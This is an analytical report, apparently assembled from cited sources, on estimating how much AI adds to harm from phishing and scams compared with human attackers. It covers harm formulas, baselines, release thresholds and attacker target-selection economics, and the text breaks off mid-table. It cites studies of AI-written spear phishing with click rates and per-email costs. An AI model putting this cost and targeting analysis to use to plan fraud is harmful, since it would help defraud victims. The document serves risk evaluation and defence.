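# Measuring how much AI adds to the harm from targeted deception, compared with skilled human attackers

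## What marginal uplift means for targeted deception

Targeted deception means deceiving a chosen person, using facts about them, to obtain money, access or information. Most of it now happens by email, text message, telephone and social media. The most studied form is phishing, which means sending a deceptive message that asks the recipient to act, usually by clicking a link, opening a file or making a payment. The *phishing* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary collects several official definitions. Most cover only the theft of information, but a measurement of harm also has to include financial losses.

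A generic phishing message goes unchanged to thousands of people. It might read, "Your mailbox is almost full. Sign in here to keep receiving mail." Spear phishing is phishing written for one person or a small group. A lecturer might get a note, apparently from the department office, saying that Thursday's seminar on river ecology has changed rooms and asking for confirmation through a link. The lure is the story used in the message, such as the full mailbox or the room change. Experimenters usually score such messages by click rate, the share of delivered messages whose link the recipient clicks.

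Other scams need no link, so click rate cannot measure them. The nearest equivalent is reply rate. In a phone scam, the caller poses as a bank, an official or a relative in trouble. In a romance scam, the deceiver spends weeks or months building an affectionate relationship online before asking for money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $929 million in reported losses from confidence and romance scams in 2025, and $3 billion from business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a trusted figure in an organization to trick its employees.

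A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text in response to requests. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent messages in many languages, summarize public information about a person and keep up a conversation. Related systems imitate voices and faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, describes executives who authorized transfers of millions to fraudsters who used such imitations. It also cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

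But criminals ran all of these scams before language models existed, and some ran them very well. The harm from scams involving AI is therefore not the same as the harm that AI adds.

### Uplift as a difference in harm

Marginal uplift is the expected harm with a given AI system available, minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Calculating uplift requires a counterfactual, meaning what the attacker would have done without the system. The uplift is different for an attacker who would have written every message by hand than for one who would have switched to another model.

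The word "uplift" causes confusion because people use it in several senses, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares. The research organization RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model. A scammer who writes emails twice as fast with AI shows uplift in RAND's sense, but this is marginal uplift in the sense of added harm only if people lose more as a result.

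Over a fixed period, such as a month, the harm from one kind of scam is a product of five factors:

**expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × conversion rate × loss per victim**

The success rate is the share of attempts that get a click or a reply. The conversion rate is the share of those clicks or replies that end in a loss to the victim.

Risk modelers use formulas similar to this one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines attackers and attempts into a single volume term, then adds up the results across different kinds of attack. Splitting the success of an attack into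 two steps is useful for scams, because a phishing experiment can count clicks but cannot ethically take people's money. Both papers measure cyber harm in dollars, which makes scams comparable but leaves out distress and damaged trust.

AI could change every factor. The number of attackers may rise as people who could not previously write a convincing message in the victim's language take up fraud. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that translation that captures regional tone has probably contributed to the global rise in attempts at business email compromise. Automated research and writing can raise attempts per attacker, but the increase may be limited because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, getting persuasive content in front of people often costs more than producing it. Personal details can raise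 the success rate. A cloned voice, or a model that keeps answering the victim's doubts, can raise the conversion rate. The loss per victim goes up if AI helps attackers reach richer or better-defended victims, which Murray and colleagues call "target uplift".

AI can also lower these factors. Email providers, for example, use it to filter phishing, which reduces the success rate. Strictly defined, marginal uplift includes what defenders do with the same system, so an evaluator who counts only attackers' use should say so.

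The product has no separate term for cost because cost acts through the other factors. Cheaper attacks draw in more attackers, let each attacker make more attempts, and make more people worth targeting.

Murray and colleagues estimated how much AI changes the harm from nine kinds of cyberattack. The scenario in which amateurs use phishing and business email compromise showed the largest proportional increase in harm from the AI of late 2025. No single factor consistently drove the change across the nine scenarios. These figures are uncertain, however. For phishing, the estimates came from language models playing the part of cybersecurity experts, with one human expert reviewing the results. The researchers told the models how well an AI system did on tests of hacking skill, because they had no suitable test of social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines). They advise against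 using the exact numbers for decisions. Their results do support the more modest point that a change in harm can come from any of the factors.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 attackers each write 500 targeted messages by hand in a month. Twenty percent of recipients click, 5% of clicks end in a loss, and each victim loses $2,000. A language model then lets each attacker send 5,000 messages a month, but these are clumsier and only 8% of recipients click.

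| | By hand | With AI | With AI, limited cash-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Success rate | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| Conversion rate | 5% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Loss per victim | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Clicks | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Victims | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Expected harm | $1 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| Marginal uplift | n/a | $3 million | $0 |

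In the middle column, the AI is less than half as good as a person at getting a click, but the harm is four times as large. Attempts rise by a factor of 10 and the success rate falls to 0.4 of its old value. Because these factors multiply, harm changes by a factor of 10 × 0.4 = 4. In general, if R is the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it, marginal uplift is (R − 1) times the original harm. At the lower success rate, attackers need to send 2.5 times as many messages as before, or 1,250 each, to do the same damage.

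In practice, AI can produce phishing emails that are less effective than human-written ones but much cheaper. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) measured click rates of 10.0% for AI-personalized emails and 24.2% for human-personalized ones, and the AI personalization cost about $0.03 per email. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, one of the research institutes behind the study, adds that human-crafted attacks cannot match the scale or price of AI phishing.

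The last column changes only the conversion rate. Attackers gain nothing from a click until cash-out, when they turn stolen access or a promised payment into money they can keep. Suppose cash-out takes skilled manual work, and each attacker can handle only five victims a month. The attackers had already reached that limit when they wrote their own messages. With AI they get four times as many clicks but no more victims, so the conversion rate falls to a quarter of what it was and the AI adds no harm. An experiment that stopped at the click would record 8% in both AI columns, even though AI adds $3 million of harm in one and none in the other.

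Even the estimate of zero added harm may not hold. The attackers no longer spend their days writing, and if they put the saved hours into cash-out, the conversion rate recovers and the harm grows. An evaluator therefore cannot take a success rate from an experiment, multiply it by a guess at the new volume and hold everything else fixed, because the factors depend on each other.

Marginal uplift should rarely be negative unless attackers misjudge how useful AI is, because they can drop a tool that does not help them. Murray and colleagues did find a decrease in harm in two of their nine scenarios, espionage by top-tier state actors and ransomware against large companies. They attribute it partly to the simulated experts' view that AI would hinder attackers, and partly to those experts giving narrower uncertainty ranges than the original estimates. The second cause is an artifact of the method,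 so these results are weak evidence that attackers' use of AI reduces harm.

### Capability, relative skill and added harm

Arguments about AI and scams often confuse three questions: whether a model can deceive, whether it deceives better than a person, and whether its availability increases harm.

Capability is the easiest to show. In 2023, Hazell used language models to generate spear-phishing emails aimed at more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, at a few cents per email. Czybik and colleagues point out that Hazell never sent them, so the exercise showed that a model could produce such emails in bulk but not whether anyone would have fallen for them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a review of the risks from openly released models, found no evidence of marginal risk in the exercise.

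Relative skill requires a human baseline, meaning the measured performance and cost of human attackers doing the same task under stated conditions. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants among four groups and recorded click rates of 54% for fully automated emails, 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for a control group. The marginal uplift implied by these results depends on what the attacker would have sent without AI. If the attacker would have sent emails as good as the experts', the success rate does not change, and marginal uplift is zero if nothing else in the formula changes either. An attacker who would have sent something like the control email gets a success rate 4.5 times as high. The experiment does not show which of these attackers is typical, or how many more messages either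 would send.

A model's skill relative to an expert's is one input to the estimate of added harm. A model can match an expert without adding any harm, or add a great deal of harm while performing much worse than one, as in the invented example.

Added harm is the hardest of the three to establish, and the evidence on it is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in experiments, but that there is little systematic evidence that they are effective in the real world. It also says that it is difficult to assess how much AI increases the overall risk of crime, because data are lacking on how often AI-enabled crime occurs and how severe it is.

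Crime statistics do not measure marginal uplift either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, the FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. That figure covers only cases where someone noticed or suspected AI. Some of those victims would have lost money to a human scammer anyway, and other people will have been deceived by AI without knowing it. The marginal uplift could therefore be well below or well above the FBI's figure.

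### Who needs the answer

AI companies need to estimate marginal uplift when they decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Several have published thresholds that are supposed to trigger extra precautions, but the thresholds measure different things. Meta's 2025 framework, as Jackson and colleagues reproduce it, covers widespread economic damage from scaled-up fraud. Its example compares AI with human criminals: a model that automates a long scam from start to finish for much less than the same services cost on the black market. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which Anterola and colleagues classify as a comparison with a counterfactual world without generative AI. They find no counterfactual in OpenAI's April 2025 cyber thresholds, which describe what a model can do.

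Jackson and colleagues object that many company thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" without defining them, and that most compare a new model with earlier AI rather than with humans or non-AI tools. They worry that each model seems to add little risk over the last one while the total risk keeps growing.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to deal with catastrophic risks, which the laws define by death or serious injury to more than 50 people or by more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. Fraud losses are usually spread across many incidents, so a model that added $1 billion a year through half a million separate losses of $2,000 might never meet the test. A regulator concerned about scams probably needs a threshold based on expected harm per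 year.

Banks, email providers and corporate security teams would use the estimate differently, to decide where to spend money. For them, the breakdown by factor matters more than the total. If AI mainly raises the number of attempts, better filtering is a natural response. If it mainly raises the conversion rate, the money may be better spent on delaying unusual payments or calling customers back. In the invented example, a bank that kept cash-out slow would hold losses at $1 million a month even as clicks quadrupled. Up to a point, training staff to click less would not reduce those losses.

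## Deciding what the attacker would do without the AI system

Marginal uplift is the harm attackers cause with an AI system minus the harm they would cause without it, so an evaluator has to decide what "without it" means before running any experiment. To measure how much harm AI as a whole adds to fraud, the evaluator compares the present with a world in which criminals have no AI. If the question is how much one new model adds, the evaluator removes only that model, and criminals can still use every other tool on the market.

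The baseline is what the attacker would do without the AI system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes AI developers' choices of baseline as "heterogeneous" and their use of marginal risk as inconsistent.

### Five possible baselines

The starkest comparison is with an attacker who has no AI at all. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline when it defines marginal risks as threats "beyond traditional attack methods". Murray and colleagues estimated the baseline from past incidents and crime data, much of it from the previous two or three years. They assumed that AI was of negligible use to attackers in that period, and cite hacking tests as support, including one on which OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024. These tests are weak evidence about phishing, because models could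 write a plausible scam email well before they were good at hacking. If some of the scams in the data already involved AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift too low.

A criminal without AI could still use a phishing kit, which bundles ready-made messages with imitation login pages. Such kits were on sale long before chatbots. Their messages may be fluent, but they are generic. Compared with a kit, AI probably adds harm mainly by tailoring messages to individuals or by answering their replies. A test of whether a model can write a clean password-reset email would not measure either ability.

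Attackers can also pay other people to tailor their messages. Meta's fraud threshold makes this kind of comparison with hired work by referring to black-market prices. AI might write no better than hired staff but be far cheaper, so the evaluator needs to know how many attackers would have paid for staff without AI.

A developer about to replace one model with another can use the older model as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists a company's previous model among the possible baselines, alongside human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and a competitor's model. Comparing versions is convenient because the developer has both, but the comparison reflects an attacker's real options only if the older model is still available.

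The last candidate is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify because its developer publishes the files needed to run it. Nobody can recall the copies, so this fallback is more durable than a commercial chatbot, which its owner may restrict or retire. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a new open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare new models with what is already available. A comparison made on release day can also go out of date, because users may later weaken the model's safety protections with further training.

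The choice among these five can matter more than anything the evaluator measures afterwards. In the earlier invented example of 100 attackers, 5% of clicks end in a loss and each victim loses $2,000. With a new model, each attacker sends 5,000 messages a month and 8% of recipients click, so victims lose $4 million a month in total.

| What attackers would do without the new model | Messages per attacker | Click rate | Victims | Harm without the new model | Marginal uplift |
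|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write every message by hand | 500 | 20% | 500 | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Use a kit with templates | 20,000 | 0.6% | 600 | $1.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Hire two writers each | 1,500 | 20% | 1,500 | $3.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Use an older model | 5,000 | 7% | 1,750 | $3.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Download an open-weight model | 5,000 | 7.8% | 1,950 | $3.9 million | $0.1 million |

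The new model is the same in every row, but its uplift is 30 times as large when compared with handwritten messages as when compared with the open-weight model. Both figures are calculated correctly, so someone worried about the model could quote the first row and its developer could quote the last.

### Applying a marginal-risk framework to Hazell's emails

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, sets out six steps for checking whether a study has shown any added risk. The steps are designed for open-weight models, but they make sense for any AI system that people might misuse. The paper scores seven studies, including the best-known early work on AI and spear phishing.

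The unsent emails to members of the UK Parliament described earlier come from *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023). Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and carried out the key steps in a few hours, so the study showed that the job took little skill or time, as well as little money.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | How Hazell's study scored |
|---|---|---|
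| 1. Threat identification | Who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would act | Clear: low-skilled attackers who leave the writing to a model |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm this misuse causes already | Partial: examples of successful attacks, but no broader analysis of the harm to society |
| 3. Existing defenses | How well current protections work, from spam filters to laws | Absent: little on how well email services and operating systems stop such messages |
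| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What the model adds, given the existing harm and defenses | Absent: no analysis of whether open models help attackers get past those defenses |
| 5. Ease of defense | How defenders could respond to the new risk | Partial: AI-based filters and controls on access, but not how robust defenses are |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusions depend on | Absent: no discussion of, for example, whether such emails were already cheap to write |

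Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies. They note that such a gap means a study cannot by itself show that open models increase the risk, not that the study is flawed. Hazell's low score also partly reflects the question's focus on open models, since the parliamentary emails came from closed models and Hazell looked at an open one only briefly. A different question would still have left the fourth row unfilled, because filling it requires response rates for the emails and for whatever an attacker would have sent instead.

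The sample emails hint at which baseline would matter. Hazell found GPT-3.5 "rather vague", so a mail merge, which drops a name and constituency into a fixed template, might have done nearly as well. GPT-4 worked in details of one member's career and upbringing, which a template cannot do. On a superficial reading, an open-weight model seemed roughly as good as GPT-3.5, though its quality varied more. GPT-3.5 might therefore have provided little uplift over either alternative, and GPT-4 rather more. These are impressions from reading a few emails, and the recipients might have disagreed.

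### Which attackers gain

In each row of the invented example, all the attackers had the same fallback, but real attackers would have different ones. Suppose 60 of the 100 would have downloaded the open-weight model, 30 would have used a kit and 10 would have written by hand. Weighting the rows accordingly gives an uplift of $1.2 million, 12 times the figure for the open-weight baseline alone. The 40 attackers who would not have used the open-weight model account for 95% of that uplift. Assuming that every attacker would have picked the best available alternative can therefore make the estimate of uplift much too low.

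What an attacker would do without AI depends largely on their skill and money. A novice may do nothing without it, in which case everything they steal with its help counts as uplift. A commodity criminal, who buys ready-made tools and aims them at strangers, could keep using those tools. A skilled fraud team already employs writers, callers and people who move the money, so AI may save it wages without adding victims, unless the team spends the savings on more attacks.

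State intelligence services have trained staff and, in some cases, perhaps their own AI. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects only "highly capable state actors" to have the resources to build offensive AI models, while other groups use off-the-shelf ones. Keeping a public model away from a state intelligence service would probably change little.

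The evidence on who gains most from AI is mixed. The NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* concludes that AI lowers the barrier to entry for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists. In Murray and colleagues' risk models, AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. However, their nine scenarios match different attackers with different crimes: amateurs with phishing, better-equipped groups with ransomware and top-tier states with espionage. The results therefore cannot show how a novice and a professional fraud team would compare on the same scam.

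Even if novices improve the most, they may not add the most harm. Suppose AI raises a novice's monthly takings from $500 to $2,000, and a fraud team's from $200,000 to $240,000. The novice's takings quadruple while the team's grow by a fifth, but it would take about 27 such novices to add as much harm as the one team. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason. It gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

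Attackers also differ in how much of a model's capability they can use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers novices, and defines uplift as the risk with a safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. It treats safeguards as slowing novices down, but not stopping them outright. Murray and colleagues instead assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. That may be reasonable for an open-weight model or a determined professional, but it could overstate the uplift for a novice using a well-protected chatbot, whatever the baseline.

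### Displacement

Suppose a gang that writes its scam emails by hand switches to a language model, then steals the same amount from the same number of people. All of its emails now involve AI, but the marginal uplift is zero. This is displacement, in which AI-assisted attacks replace attacks that would have happened anyway. In the first row of the invented table, victims lose $4 million to AI-written messages, but they would have lost $1 million of that to handwritten ones.

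Displacement is one reason the FBI's count of AI-related complaints does not measure uplift, and it affects security firms' counts too. Hazell cites the security firm Darktrace, which observed a 135% increase in novel social engineering attacks on its customers between January and February 2023 and attributed it to the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Attackers who only switched writing tools might produce an increase in novel attacks without sending more messages. To rule this out, an evaluator would need the total number of attacks by old and new methods. The total should include other kinds of scam, since a gang that takes up AI-written email may be giving up telephone fraud. Scammers also compete for victims, so some of the money one takes with AI would otherwise have gone to another.

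Attackers can also use a new model in place of other models. Williams and colleagues consider what happens when a company weakens its safeguards because a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Total misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

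Williams and colleagues' main example is a terrorist who wants to build a biological weapon. Fraud may be different. A scammer who can try several tools and see within days which one brings in money seems more likely to find the best model and switch to it. But this is a guess, and Williams and colleagues also argue from general reasoning rather than from data on how criminals switch. Researchers could collect such data by following a group of scammers after an AI company bans their accounts. If the attacks soon resumed at the old rate with another model, the company's model was adding little.

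### When the baseline rises

If attackers can fall back on other models, the baseline rises whenever somebody releases a better one. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (a workshop paper also cited as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*), describe two ways to handle this. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. Like Jackson and colleagues, they worry that small increments can hide a growing total, a problem they attribute to post-AI baselines.

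Suppose fraud losses are $1 million a month, and a regulator accepts any release that adds less than $500,000 a month. If ten models in a row each add $300,000, all ten pass, and losses rise to $4 million a month.

A percentage limit allows greater losses in the long run than a fixed dollar limit. If each release may add 15% to losses, ten releases can multiply them by about four, and twenty by about sixteen. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of "exponential growth in risk" when existing models serve as the baseline, and that description is accurate for a percentage limit. Under a fixed dollar limit, losses grow only linearly, though still without a ceiling.

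Competition could speed this up. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models. They point out that the least responsible developer could then set the standard for everyone.

Evaluators could instead compare every model with the same fixed set of tools, such as those available in 2023. In the example, the second release would then show an uplift of $600,000 and fail. Evaluators would still have to estimate how much harm fraud would cause today if attackers had only the old tools, because defenses, payment systems and criminal gangs would have changed since 2023 even without better AI. This estimate gets harder to make every year.

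Another reply is cumulative accounting, which keeps the rising baseline but adds up the increments. If H₀ is the monthly harm before the first release and Hₙ is the harm after release number n, then:

**(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (Hₙ − Hₙ₋₁) = Hₙ − H₀**

The terms in between cancel, so with perfect information the running total is the same as the uplift against a fixed baseline. In practice, errors can add up, so if each of ten estimates is $100,000 too low, the total is $1 million too low. The accounts also need figures from every developer, including those outside the regulator's reach.

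Evaluators have to count the harm each model adds in the order the models were released. Suppose two companies offer equally good models that together add $3 million a month to the harm. If either company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other, so each company can truthfully claim that its model adds nothing. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

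*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and rejects the concept as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, because it lets developers feel bad only about what they add to a danger that others are already creating. This seems right as a complaint about treating a small uplift as permission to release, but it doesn't make the small figure wrong. If attackers really would have switched to the ninth model, withholding the tenth prevents $300,000 of harm a month and leaves the other $3.7 million in place. A company deciding about one release needs that marginal figure, while a regulator deciding whether $4 million a month is tolerable needs the fixed baseline or the running total. An evaluator should therefore report both figures and name the baseline for each.

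## How cost and target selection limit an attacker

In the invented examples so far, each attacker sends a fixed number of messages to a given list of people. Real attackers choose how many people to attack and which ones, and they stop when attacking one more person would probably cost more than it would bring in. An AI system that makes attacks cheaper makes more people worth attacking, so it can add victims without making any message more convincing.

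Much of the economic analysis of this choice comes from *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) and later papers by the same Microsoft researcher. Herley argued that most internet users escape harm each year, even though many neglect basic precautions, because most attacks that could succeed would be unprofitable. This argument depends on what an attack costs, so it needs re-examining now that AI can do much of the work.

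### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Let C(N) be the total cost of attacking N people. An attack is scalable if

**C(2N) ≪ 2C(N)**

where ≪ means "is much less than". In other words, the total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Bulk spam is like this, because once the mailing list and the sending system exist, another million messages cost very little. In a non-scalable attack, each person needs some separate work, so reaching twice as many people costs about twice as much.

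That difference means the non-scalable attacker can reach far fewer people. Herley uses the example of a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign broke even, it cost $2,800, which at the minimum wage would pay for an hour on each of only 386 targets.

Targeted messages work better than generic ones, but not by enough to make up for reaching so few people. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a targeted one. The targeted email's success rate was 4.5 times as high, but the spam campaign reached about 900,000 times as many people. To compete, the targeted attacker has to take far more from each victim, which is possible only if a few people have most of the money and the attacker can tell who they are. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so most people are not worth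 an hour of the attacker's time. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) makes the same point using pets' names. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, classes generic phishing as scalable and spear phishing as non-scalable. Scams that start with bulk email but need a long conversation with everyone who replies become non-scalable at the first reply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the same restriction as a choice between breadth and depth. An attacker could target millions of people generically or a few with great care, but almost never both. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to change this.

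The cost figures mostly support them. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their AI phishing tool took 260 hours to build, worth about $16,120, and then cost five cents an email for computing and web domains. At those rates, 5,000 emails cost $16,370 and 10,000 cost $16,620. Doubling the number of people raises the total cost by 1.5%, which easily meets the definition of a scalable attack. At 10 million emails, though, doubling the number almost doubles the cost, because every email needs its own computation, so the attack is no longer scalable in the strict sense. But the work on each person now costs cents instead of an hour's wages, and Herley's argument against spear phishing ordinary people relied on that work being expensive.

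The number of people an attacker must target before the tool pays for itself depends on the share of clicks that lead to money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figures for that share, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing and got break-even points between about 2,800 and 46,000 people. They left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so the true numbers are probably higher.

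Some attacks earn too little per email to justify spending even a fraction of a cent on personalization. Each email in the old spam campaign earned $0.000008 on average, so multiplying the response by 4.5 would have added less than $0.00003 per email. Generating a personalized email costs $0.002 to $0.004, according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), or roughly 70 to 140 times that added revenue. Personalization at that cost is profitable only where victims are more common, or worth more, than the customers of that campaign.

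### When it pays to attack everyone

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) shifted the focus from attackers' reach to their choice of targets. The model uses a few symbols, shown here with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | People in the population | 1,000,000 |
| M | Viable targets, from whom the attacker would make a net profit | 10,000 |
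| d = M/N | Victim density, the share of people who are viable targets | 1% |
| C | Cost of attacking one person | $10 |
| G | Net gain from attacking a viable target | $90 |
| tp | True positive rate, the share of viable targets attacked | Attacker's choice |
| fp | False positive rate, the share of everyone else attacked | Attacker's choice |

G is the attacker's gain after paying C, so each victim in the example loses $100. An attack on anyone else loses the attacker $10. Herley counts an attack as a success only if the attacker gets the money out, so stealing a bank password without extracting any money is a failure. "Success" in this model therefore covers both the success rate and the conversion rate in the formula for expected harm.

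The attacker's expected profit is the gain from viable targets minus the money wasted on everyone else:

**profit = N × (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C)**

An attacker who goes after the whole population has tp = 1 and fp = 1. The profit is then positive if dG > (1 − d)C, which rearranges to

**d > C/(G + C)**

In the example, C/(G + C) is 10%, but only 1% of people are viable targets. Attacking all one million people would earn $900,000 from the viable targets and lose $9.9 million on the rest. Spam can still be profitable because its cost per person is so close to zero that almost any density of victims is enough.

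### Choosing whom to attack

If attacking everyone loses money, the attacker has to pick the better prospects. Suppose the attacker gives each person a score based on visible facts, such as their job or neighborhood. In Herley's model, the scores of non-viable people form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of viable people form the same curve with a mean of about 1.81. The curves overlap, so some non-viable people score higher than some viable people. The attacker sets a cut-off and attacks everyone above it.

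A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the results of every possible cut-off, with fp on the horizontal axis and tp on the vertical. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the attacker attacks nobody, to the top right, where the attacker attacks everybody. It rises steeply at first, because the highest scores are much more common among viable people, and then flattens. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how good the scores are. Here it is 0.9, so a randomly chosen viable person outscores a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time.

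Lowering the cut-off a little adds some people of each type. If tp rises by Δtp and fp by Δfp, the attacker gains N × d × G × Δtp and loses N × (1 − d) × C × Δfp. It is worth continuing until the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is

**Δtp/Δfp = ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)**

More simply, the rule is to attack anyone whose chance of being viable is greater than C/(G + C). In the example, that threshold is 10%, because the $90 gained from one success covers nine failures at $10 each.

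With d = 1/100 and G/C = 9, the best slope is 99 × 1/9 = 11. On this curve, Herley finds that the attacker attacks 34% of viable targets and 1.3% of everyone else. Because non-viable people outnumber viable ones by 99 to 1, the attacker attacks about 16,000 people to find 3,400 victims. About 21% of the attacks succeed, and the attacker never contacts the other 6,600 viable targets.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of an attack from $10 to $1 and changes nothing else. Victims still lose $100 each, so the net gain G rises to $99 and the best slope falls to 99 × 1/99 = 1. The attacker can now expect to profit from attacking anyone with more than a 1% chance of being viable. The last column of the table also assumes that the AI's messages are less persuasive, so only half as many people are viable.

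| | By hand, $10 per attack | With AI, $1 per attack | With less persuasive AI, $1 per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim density | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Viable targets attacked | 34% | 82% | 70% |
| Population attacked | 1.6% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Attacks that succeed | 21% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Victims | 3,400 | 8,200 | 3,500 |
| Harm to victims | $340,000 | $820,000 | $350,000 |
| Attacker's spending | $160,000 | $190,000 | $100,000 |
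| Cost per success | $48 | $23 | $29 |
| Attacker's profit | $180,000 | $630,000 | $250,000 |

In the middle column, the success rate is four-fifths lower than the human attacker's, but the harm has more than doubled. The AI is exactly as persuasive as the person, and its success rate is lower only because the attacker has worked further down the list, to people who weren't worth spending $10 to target. In the last column, the AI is worse at deceiving people and its success rate is about a sixth of the human's, but there are still slightly more victims.

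Comparing success rates from attackers' own records could therefore rank the attackers in the wrong order. To compare the skill of a person and an AI system, an evaluator has to give both the same targets. To estimate the harm, the evaluator also has to work out which targets each would have chosen.

In the middle column, each attack costs a tenth as much, but the cost per success falls by only about half. The attacker spends most of the savings on people who turn out not to be viable targets.

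AI might also improve the scores. Raising the AUC from 0.9 to 0.95 while keeping the cost at $10 would increase the number of victims to about 5,500 and the success rate to 28%. Cheaper attacks also add harm, even though they lower the success rate. Herley doubted that attackers could get very good at selection where victims are rare, because they need many examples to learn what victims look like. An attacker who can afford a few hundred thousand attempts would collect those examples much faster.

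The model assumes that gathering facts about a person takes little effort compared with attacking them. That was doubtful for manual spear phishing. When Heiding and colleagues did it for four targets, research took an average of 23 minutes and writing took 10. A human attacker would have done most of the work before knowing whether the person was worth attacking. AI brings the process closer to the model's assumption by reducing the effort of research as well.

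Cheap attempts also protect an attacker from bad luck. Herley imagines an attacker with a budget of $10,000 and an attack that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries. Even if the attack is very profitable on average, there is a 60% chance that the money runs out before the first success. Attackers who fear this will stick to the targets most likely to fall for the attack. At two cents per attempt, the same budget buys 500,000 attempts, so a long run of failures hardly matters.

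### Why an implausible lure can pay

The classic advance-fee scam offers a share of a fortune stuck in Nigeria, then asks for money to release it. By 2012 the story was widely mocked, yet Herley found that 51% of the scam emails collected on one website mentioned Nigeria, and a further 34% mentioned another West African country. Since the scammers were making up the story, they could surely have chosen a different country.

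Herley's explanation is that the lure selects targets in place of the score. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long exchange, and the scammer wastes time on people who reply, then become suspicious and drop out. An absurd story puts most of these people off at the start, leaving the few who are likely to pay.

Some invented numbers show how this can work. Each victim here loses $2,000.

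| | Plausible lure | Implausible lure |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 500 |
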